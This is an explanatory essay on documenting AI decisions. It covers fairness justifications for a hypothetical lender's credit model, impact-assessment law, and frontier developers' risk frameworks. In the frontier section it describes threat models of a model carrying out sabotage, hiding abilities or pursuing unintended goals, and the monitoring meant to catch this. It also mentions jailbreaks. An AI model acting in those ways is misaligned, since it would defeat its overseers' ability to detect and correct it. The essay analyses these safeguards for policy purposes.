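A different decision tree might lead to a different fairness criterion. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, offer a flowchart built on twelve considerations. When base rates differ a lot for no apparent reason, they recommend comparing the underlying scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Ruf and Detyniecki apply their tree to insurance fraud and note that other reasoning could lead to a different result in the same case.

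*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, focuses more on documentation. It lists what a developer should record so that an assessor can check it. The catalogue puts automated lending in its highest category of need for protection, so our lender would have to complete the whole chapter on fairness, naming the groups at risk and explaining which kinds of unequal treatment it considers acceptable. For example, an insurer might defend premiums that vary with age, but the catalogue treats car insurance premiums that vary with gender as undesirable.

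The lender would then choose a formal criterion, explain how it dealt with conflicting ones and set a target range. It would test the model on new data, monitor it in use and document any target it missed. The catalogue lists 19 legitimate definitions of fairness, including both equal precision and equal false positive rates. The lender must show that the criterion it chose fits its own account of fairness, but it is free to decide what that account is.

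The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, designed its Fairness Position Statement for a wider audience. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a workbook for civil servants, asks project teams to state in plain language which fairness criteria their system uses and why. Teams then publish the statement so that everyone affected can review it. But they prepare it only after finalising the criteria, which makes the criteria harder for the public to change.

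In *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) propose that developers publish their path through a decision tree, with a reason at each branch. Their example is a rapid Covid-19 test that might be less fair to one age group than another. At the branch about reliable outcomes, the developer would explain that a slower PCR test can establish who really has the virus. If our lender published its path, a critic could object at that branch, because the lender has no such test for the applicants it refused.

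### A sample justification

Here is a short justification that our lender might write, using the figures above:

> The lender will equalise wrongful refusals. Among applicants who would have repaid, the share it refuses may differ between groups A and B by at most two percentage points, compared with 15 now. The lender chose this criterion because a wrongful refusal harms someone who could have repaid, and who may now have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price. To meet it, the lender will flag fewer people in group A and will not refuse more people in group B. Per 1,000 applicants in group A, it expects to make 75 more good loans and 150 more bad ones, and it accepts this. Its lawyers must first confirm that separate cut-offs for the two groups would not be direct discrimination. The lender rejected equal precision because the model already meets it while wrongly refusing applicants in group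 A four times as often. It rejected equal approval rates because, with 700 refusals split evenly, it would have to refuse at least 150 people in group B who would repay. The lender cannot see whether people it refuses would have repaid, so each year it will approve a small random sample of flagged applicants. It will return to equal precision if the new cut-off leads to more than 200 additional bad loans per 1,000 applicants in group A. It will adopt equal approval rates if an independent study finds that past discrimination or faulty records explain most of the difference in default rates.

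The last paragraph matters most for anyone who wants to hold the lender to its reasons, because without it the lender could respond to any bad result with a new argument for the same choice.

### The limits of a good justification

A rival lender with the same figures could justify equal precision just as well. It could argue that a refusal should rest on equally strong evidence whatever the applicant's group, and that lending to another 150 people who will default does not help them. Barr and colleagues accept that a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a model is fair and both be right.

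The law often doesn't settle which definition of fairness to use either. Barr and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act does not define fairness, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues more broadly that regulations demand fairness without specifying a definition. Researchers also still disagree. Barr and colleagues consider it widely accepted that comparing error rates was the wrong test for COMPAS, while Smola and Smola describe the wider debate, which began with educational and employment tests in the 1960s, as unresolved.

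A lender also keeps a good deal of freedom after choosing a criterion. Suppose a better model cut wrongful refusals to 2% in group A and 0.5% in group B. The difference of 1.5 points would meet the limit in the sample justification, but the lender would still wrongly refuse people in group A four times as often as people in group B. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can matter. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) found that decisions about how to run the test could also significantly change a model's fairness score without any change to the model, and calls exploiting this "fairness hacking".

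The lender could also try every criterion, keep the one its model already passes and write the reasons afterwards. A reader of the finished document could not tell. Researchers guard against this by registering their plans before they see results. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, publicly registered its hypotheses and a list of things it would not test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, includes a check on whether a dated public plan existed before the developers built the evaluation. The lender could file its criterion with a regulator before testing its model. This would prevent it from choosing the criterion to fit the result, but not from choosing a bad one. As *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out, researchers can register a metric that is a poor proxy for real-world success.

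A metric can also miss an important harm. Leslie and colleagues give an example in a training exercise about software that helps family doctors diagnose skin conditions. Its developers had made it perform equally well across ethnic groups, but in a pilot it often misdiagnosed patients with dark skin. It worked better for Black patients with lighter skin than for those with darker skin, and the average for Black patients hid the difference. The developers added more images of dark skin and began comparing results by skin type. They could have written an excellent justification for their original metric, because ethnicity is an obvious thing to check.

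Other researchers have found similar gaps between metrics and harm. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined software that flags struggling students to their advisers, and found that adjustments could satisfy the fairness metrics on a dashboard while the burden of errors stayed the same or got worse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which researchers rebalanced the data and seemed to reach parity on the usual measures. A disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers treat matched applicants. Our lender's criterion covers refusals but not interest rates, so the lender could meet it while charging creditworthy borrowers in group A higher rates.

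These are serious limits, but a written reason at least gives critics something specific to dispute. For example, the lender argued against equal approval rates by assuming 700 refusals, yet its own plan would reduce the total to 475. With perfect foresight, splitting 475 refusals evenly would require the lender to refuse only about 38 creditworthy people in group B, not 150. The real model would refuse more creditworthy people than that, so the lender might still have a case, but it would need a better argument. Outsiders could not have found the mistake if the lender had published only its approval rates.

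Applicants might also question whether one criterion should cover every characteristic. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked people to choose criteria for a credit model. Of the 26 participants who focused on outcomes, only six chose the same criterion for every characteristic they selected.

Written justifications help only if they reach people who can use them and someone answers the objections. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends that vendors of hiring tools disclose, when they sign a contract, which definition of fairness a tool optimises for and which others it is incompatible with. A lender that buys part of its credit model needs the same information, or it may have to defend a choice its supplier made. Ruf and Detyniecki have a more modest aim for their published decision paths, which is to maintain users' confidence.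 A clear explanation may well do that even when users would have chosen differently and cannot change the result.

### Justifying a model's general behaviour

Developers of general-purpose models also publish reasons for choices that no fairness metric covers, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page document whose primary audience is Claude. Earlier versions were closer to a list of rules. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the new one explains the reasons behind each principle, which should help Claude apply them to situations that Anthropic did not foresee. It also keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons.

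*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank Claude's responses. The constitution's reasons may therefore shape the model's behaviour as well as explain it. Our lender's justification, by contrast, affects the credit model only if the staff act on it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI revises it from time to time and announces the changes with dates, so critics can see when its position changed. The update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). It also added a section on being clear about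 capabilities and limits.

It is harder to check whether a model lives up to such a document than whether our lender meets its two-point limit. The lender's limit is a number, and an outsider with the right records could estimate whether the lender meets it. No obvious number measures how clear a model is about its own limits, and two careful testers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model was clear.

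## Formal risk assessments of AI systems

Our lender's third document is the impact assessment. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also write risk assessments, but about whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe. Because no such catastrophe has happened, a developer has to rely on argument, whereas the lender can count refusals and defaults in its own records.

### The steps for an application

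The lender first defines the scope of the assessment, which includes the model, the loans it will cover and the process around it. The loan officer who reviews each recommendation is part of that scope, because a careful reviewer can catch model mistakes that a careless one would miss. The lender then lists the people the system may affect, starting with applicants. A refusal can also hurt an applicant's family or employees, and some people may never apply if they hear that the lender turns people like them away.

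For each group, the lender writes down the possible harms and estimates how likely and how severe they are. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 100 of every 1,000 applicants in group A, so the lender has a figure for likelihood. Severity is harder to estimate because one applicant may borrow elsewhere at a slightly higher rate, while another may lose the house she was about to buy. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from one to five and multiply the scores. This method is convenient but crude, because it gives a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a very unlikely disaster (1 × 5).

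The next step covers mitigation and the risk that remains after it. Under the lender's plan to flag fewer people in group A, the remaining risk includes 25 wrongful refusals per 1,000. An honest assessment must also list the plan's 150 additional bad loans as a new harm.

A senior manager then accepts the remaining risk or sends the model back. This sign-off means little if the manager cannot stop the launch or earns a bonus for launching. Finally, the lender sets a date for reviewing the assessment and lists events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a new version of Claude or a jump in defaults.

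### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada's federal government has turned these steps into a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Under a directive that took effect in 2019, a department must complete it before deploying an automated decision system and must publish the result. The directive doesn't cover private lenders, so suppose a federal department wants to use our lender's model for a small-business loan programme.

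Most of the department's answers score points. For example, the department gets one point if the effects of a decision are reversible and four if they are irreversible. The tool adds up the points for areas such as the algorithm, the data and the effects on people, and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum to give the raw impact score. A separate group of questions awards points for precautions, such as testing the data for bias or giving applicants a way to challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The final score determines the impact level, which determines the department's duties.

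| Final score | Impact level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system |
| 26–50% | II | The system |
| 51–75% | III | A person |
| 76–100% | IV | A person |

Suppose the department's raw score is 54%. If it earns 78% of the points for precautions, its score isn't reduced and the system stays at level III, so a person must decide every application. If it earns 82%, its final score is 54 × 0.85, or about 46%. That puts the system at level II, where the model may refuse applicants without a person taking part. The department must still have an outside expert review the system, because that requirement begins at level II.

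The reduction gives departments a reason to take precautions, but listing a few more of them can also mean that a person no longer checks each refusal. Points for precautions are added together, so strong privacy measures can make up for weak bias testing. The department also answers the questions itself. The score sorts systems into levels fairly consistently, but it doesn't estimate how many people the department will wrongly refuse.

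### Legal duties to assess an application

European data protection law has required impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data since May 2018. Automated credit decisions qualify because the law explicitly covers systematic profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The lender must describe what it does with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out its precautions.

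The European Union's AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using its model, our lender would have to record how and how often it will use the model, which groups may be affected, and what harm they may suffer. It would also have to describe its human oversight and its plans for handling complaints, and then report the results to a regulator. It could build on its data protection assessment, which covers some of the same matters.

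The duty to carry out a fundamental rights assessment was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it, along with most other rules for such systems, to 2 December 2027. In December 2026 a European lender must therefore carry out a data protection assessment but not yet a fundamental rights one. Neither law sets an acceptable number of wrongful loan refusals.

Federal law in the United States does not generally require assessments of private AI systems, and the states have been hesitant to require them. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required lenders and other users of high-risk systems to assess those systems every year. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of impact assessments. The new law is due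 to take effect in January 2027.

California went further through its privacy regulations, which since January 2026 have required businesses to assess the risks before they start using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before then, and the first submissions to the state's privacy agency are due in April 2028. But California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so much of our lender's file on an applicant would be exempt.

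### How developers assess frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, start with a threat model, which is a specific account of how their system could contribute to a catastrophe. In one common threat model, someone with an ordinary science degree uses a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes a realistic danger, and runs evaluations to see whether the system has reached that level. The developer might test the system's knowledge of virology, or compare how well novices do laboratory work with and without its help. If the system reaches the threshold, the developer needs safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous answers and tighter security against theft. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release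 the system.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds, and for each one Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
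|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Apply such safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded teams |
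| People rely on a model so heavily that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model won't do so |
| Models automate research and development or dramatically speed it up | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the models themselves and insiders up to the chief executive |

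Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company offers to the public, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Covering internal models matters because a model can do damage inside the company that built it, long before any customer uses it. For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss whether its internal deployments since the last report still look reasonable.

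The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into eight claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Others are that if a model did try to cause harm, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe. A reader who rejects one claim can see which others still give reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. The review may expose bad reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the conclusion is right, because the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

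Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings show that Anthropic thinks the risk is rising, but they are much vaguer than our lender's 100 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applicants, because two readers could attach very different probabilities to "low".

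Anthropic's experts draft each report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. At least 200 employees must see the full text. Anthropic will also commission a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

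### The rewrite of February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. One past edition of the policy let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and confirmed that nothing more was needed. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

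The promise had always contained an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

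By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble telling whether its models had passed certain thresholds. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

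Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the language that implied a pause. The new version kept the existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile state, into recommendations for the industry. In return, Anthropic added the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, many with target dates. The company grades its own progress on these goals and doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

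Anthropic's announcement gives collective action as a main reason. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, it loses its influence over how fast the technology develops, and they determine the speed. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

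Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy but wrote in his own name, adds an argument about incentives in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop or slow its work, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He had pushed for the change for about a year, so he isn't neutral, but his account is believable because it reflects badly on his own employer. The same problem affects if-then rules generally, because a harsher automatic consequence creates a stronger temptation to misjudge whether the condition has been met, especially when the company applies the test itself.

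Karnofsky still credits the old policy with one clear success. He believes Anthropic would not, without something like it, have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The work needed help from busy people in many departments, and a public requirement gave them a reason to cooperate. He concludes that goals work best when ambitious but achievable. The goal of protecting a model from the most capable states was so far out of reach that it gave staff little to work on.

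Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They thought that dropping the explicit promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have attracted much more attention than publishing a worrying report. They also feared that companies that had copied the old policy would weaken their own without adding any transparency. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They added that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

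They became more positive on closer reading. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they thought an honest account of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, because no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

The roadmap has produced some results since then. One goal was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the outside researchers Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That fits Karnofsky's view of achievable goals. A company that chooses its own goals can choose easy ones, but when Anthropic set this one, it was only moderately confident of meeting it.

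### When Anthropic declared a threshold met

A precise definition may not settle whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic, for example, considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

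Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the observed rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That expected rate can only be estimated.

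Anthropic has also revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the progress of AI systems, because a reader could have taken the earlier wording to mean the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows progress, so the overall pace stays the same. Both changes are defensible, but Anthropic made them while its models were approaching the threshold.

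In August Anthropic reported that it had not met the threshold, but said it was less sure than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the unpublished figures in the report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. This difference can hardly matter for safety and is surely smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

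On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner found the statement in an amendment to the company's share prospectus but found no separate announcement on its website. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. The policy allows this with good reason, since benchmarks lag behind research and a company that waited for them would act too late. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic has not published them.

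The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more honest about a threshold when crossing it has milder consequences. The threat of lawsuits could also explain the declaration, because a company that sells shares can be sued if its prospectus leaves out an important risk. The declaration committed Anthropic mainly to the research, monitoring and reporting in its own plan, and did not oblige it to stop anything. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. The policy lets the company take such a step whenever it sees fit.

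### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to Anthropic's old policy. It has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

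Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that, with suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so this ability alone would not cross any of them. Two companies with similar models can therefore reach different formal results because they chose to assess different threats.

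In August, while OpenAI was still studying whether Astra had reached the Critical level, it was already rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was also adding monitoring that increased its computing needs by about a fifth, which suggests that it took the risks seriously, although the timing of the rewrite raises the suspicion that it may have been trying to escape a rule that was about to apply.

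OpenAI has since proposed moving assessments earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those industries do.

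The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. Neither of the other two companies has a separate threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to alert it before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For the AI research levels, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. All three developers therefore now assess some models before customers have access to them, and each company's own leaders make the final decision.

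### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer can measure a model's absolute risk, which is the danger it poses after safeguards, or its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds given that other companies' models already exist. The choice may determine whether the developer releases the model.

Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model will help someone carry out a mass attack. It estimates the chance for its new model at 10 in 10,000, so under the absolute standard it must not release the model. But a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, and most attackers who would use one could use the other. The company estimates that releasing its model would raise the total chance from 10 in 10,000 to 10.5 in 10,000. That increase is half the company's limit, so under the marginal standard it may release the model.

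The marginal argument makes sense if the rival will keep selling its model whatever the company does, because holding back would then prevent very little harm and deprive people of a useful product. But the rival can now make the same argument about the company's model. Each release looks acceptable, neither firm withdraws, and the public faces a risk more than ten times the limit the company set for itself. The argument also fails if refusing to release would have persuaded the rival or a government to act. And it depends on an estimate of the rival's safeguards, which an outsider usually knows little about.

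Anthropic's policy allows marginal arguments but makes them harder to use. Each report must analyse the absolute risk of every threat. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which is a real check, though still internal to the company.

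OpenAI has a similar exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

Anthropic has also made promises that require more caution depending on its competitors' progress and safeguards. If it has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards or wait until it can. Otherwise, these promises do not require it to wait. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so the promises may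 seldom apply.

### What the law now requires in writing

Several governments have made parts of these frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must follow the framework, review it every year and give reasons for any important change. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

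New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows the Californian model, including the published framework. But developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework and, before it puts a high-risk general-purpose model on the market, send the EU's AI Office a report on that model. It must also set criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, and it may release the model only if the model meets them. California's law has no such condition for release. Under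 the Code, though, the developer proposes the criteria and makes the first judgement of whether the model meets them.

These laws give companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so writing a demanding framework is riskier than writing a modest one. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for their legal duties. Anthropic has a compliance framework apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's own policy goes beyond the law in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore put its most ambitious goals in the voluntary document, where missing them would mainly hurt its reputation, and promise only what it is sure to deliver in the document that a court can enforce.

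## Theory and experiments on justifying decisions in writing

The threat of a penalty may make a developer keep the promises in its framework. It is less clear that writing such a document, or the justification and impact assessment our lender writes, leads anyone to make better decisions. Theorists have given good reasons both to expect this and to doubt it.

### How writing might improve a decision

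A person who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look for its weak points before a critic finds them. Suppose an analyst at our lender wants the model to count frequent job changes against applicants. If she expects someone to ask why, she may check whether job changes predict default equally well among seasonal workers, and find that they don't. Psychologists call this preemptive self-criticism. It depends on her expecting a critic, so it can work even if nobody reads what she wrote.

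Coglianese and Lazer argue that a duty to plan puts the knowledge of the firm as a whole to use. That knowledge is often scattered. At a lender, for example, loan officers may know which employers issue unreliable payslips, and complaints staff may know which refusals were mistakes, while the people who built the model know neither. If an assessment requires all of them to contribute, the lender could make a better decision without anyone thinking harder.

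Selbst sees two goals for impact assessments: to get developers to reflect early and to give regulators a record they can learn from. The record could be valuable even if writing it did not improve developers' thinking. If twenty lenders all wrote that they had no way to estimate how often they wrongly refused loans, a regulator would learn that the problem was common in the industry.

### How it might change only the paperwork

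The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of symbolic compliance from her research on American employment law. That law forbids discrimination but is vague about what an employer must do to prevent it. Employers respond by creating visible measures, such as human resources offices, diversity officers and training courses. Managers then start to discuss discrimination in their own terms, as a litigation risk or a question of how diversity can raise profits. All of this can happen without bad faith, and it ends with judges treating the offices and courses as evidence that the employer obeyed the law, even if the workplace is no fairer.

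A law that required our lender to "consider fairness" could have the same result. The lender would set up a committee and give it a template to fill in, and a court might later accept the completed templates as proof that the lender had treated applicants fairly.

Selbst expects firms to reshape impact assessments in this way, because their discretion lets managers fit the rule to their existing priorities. He concludes that assessments will improve design only in "organizations motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". He is more hopeful about the records that assessments produce. That seems a little optimistic, because a firm that does not care about the purpose of an assessment has little reason to write a candid one. A regulator with many assessments could at least compare them and question the firms whose answers stood out.

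The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot examine an organisation's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling that work, and the organisation responds by making those systems easy to inspect. At our lender, an auditor could confirm in an afternoon that a named loan officer had signed off every refusal. Finding out whether the officers had read the files would take much longer, so the lender would have more reason to make sure refusals were signed than to improve its reviews.

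Translating a social goal into business terms can also advance that goal. Some scholars of privacy law argue that companies take privacy more seriously once managers treat it as an ordinary business risk. This works as long as the goal and the firm's interests align, so a useful test of any written procedure is whether the firm still pursues the goal when they conflict. Our lender's plan to equalise wrongful refusals would cost it money in extra bad loans. If the lender carried out the plan after writing its justification, this would be much better evidence against Edelman's theory than a dozen documents recommending changes that cost nothing.

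### When having to explain oneself helps

Psychologists have studied this question mostly by telling some people in an experiment that they will have to justify their judgements. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed an already large literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. One of their main questions was when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

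The research suggests that accountability is most likely to improve judgement under three conditions:

- People learn that they will have to explain themselves before they see the evidence or commit to a view.
- They do not know what their audience thinks.
- They expect the audience to judge how they reached the decision, not how it turned out.

Timing matters because people who have already committed to a decision tend to use their intelligence to defend it. The audience matters because someone who knows its views can save effort by adopting them. Our analyst doesn't need to study job changes if she knows her manager wants to count them. When she doesn't know what he thinks, she has to prepare for several possible objections. The third condition is more disputed. The usual argument for it is that people judged on results become anxious and stick with a failing choice, because abandoning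 it would mean admitting a mistake.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), written for the American intelligence agencies, summarises the evidence on accountability. In some experiments, accountable people gave better calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own hypotheses. In others, they became more defensive, invested more in projects that were already failing, avoided risk and ambiguity rather indiscriminately, and were more easily distracted by information of little value. This distraction is a particular worry with long documents, where an analyst who wants to look thorough might give weight to an applicant's email provider simply because it was in the file.

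People at work may be even more attentive to their audience than people in a laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. The experiment found that accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Political leaders rarely have to guess what the people they answer to think. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that such leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters.

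The effect of accountability also depends on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports a series of studies in which accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or depended heavily on chance. Sometimes it made performance worse, though certain types of accountability helped in some contexts. These results are discouraging for frontier risk reports, because estimating the chance that a new model will help someone cause a catastrophe is both politically charged and very uncertain.

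These conditions also suggest which AI documents are more likely to improve decisions. In the experiments, the effect depends on when people learn that they must explain themselves, which may be long before they write anything. If our lender requires a justification for every model, its analysts know from the start that they will have to write one, but if a regulator demands one for a model already in use, they will probably defend the model. Datasheets are well timed, because dataset creators are supposed to read the questions before collecting any data.

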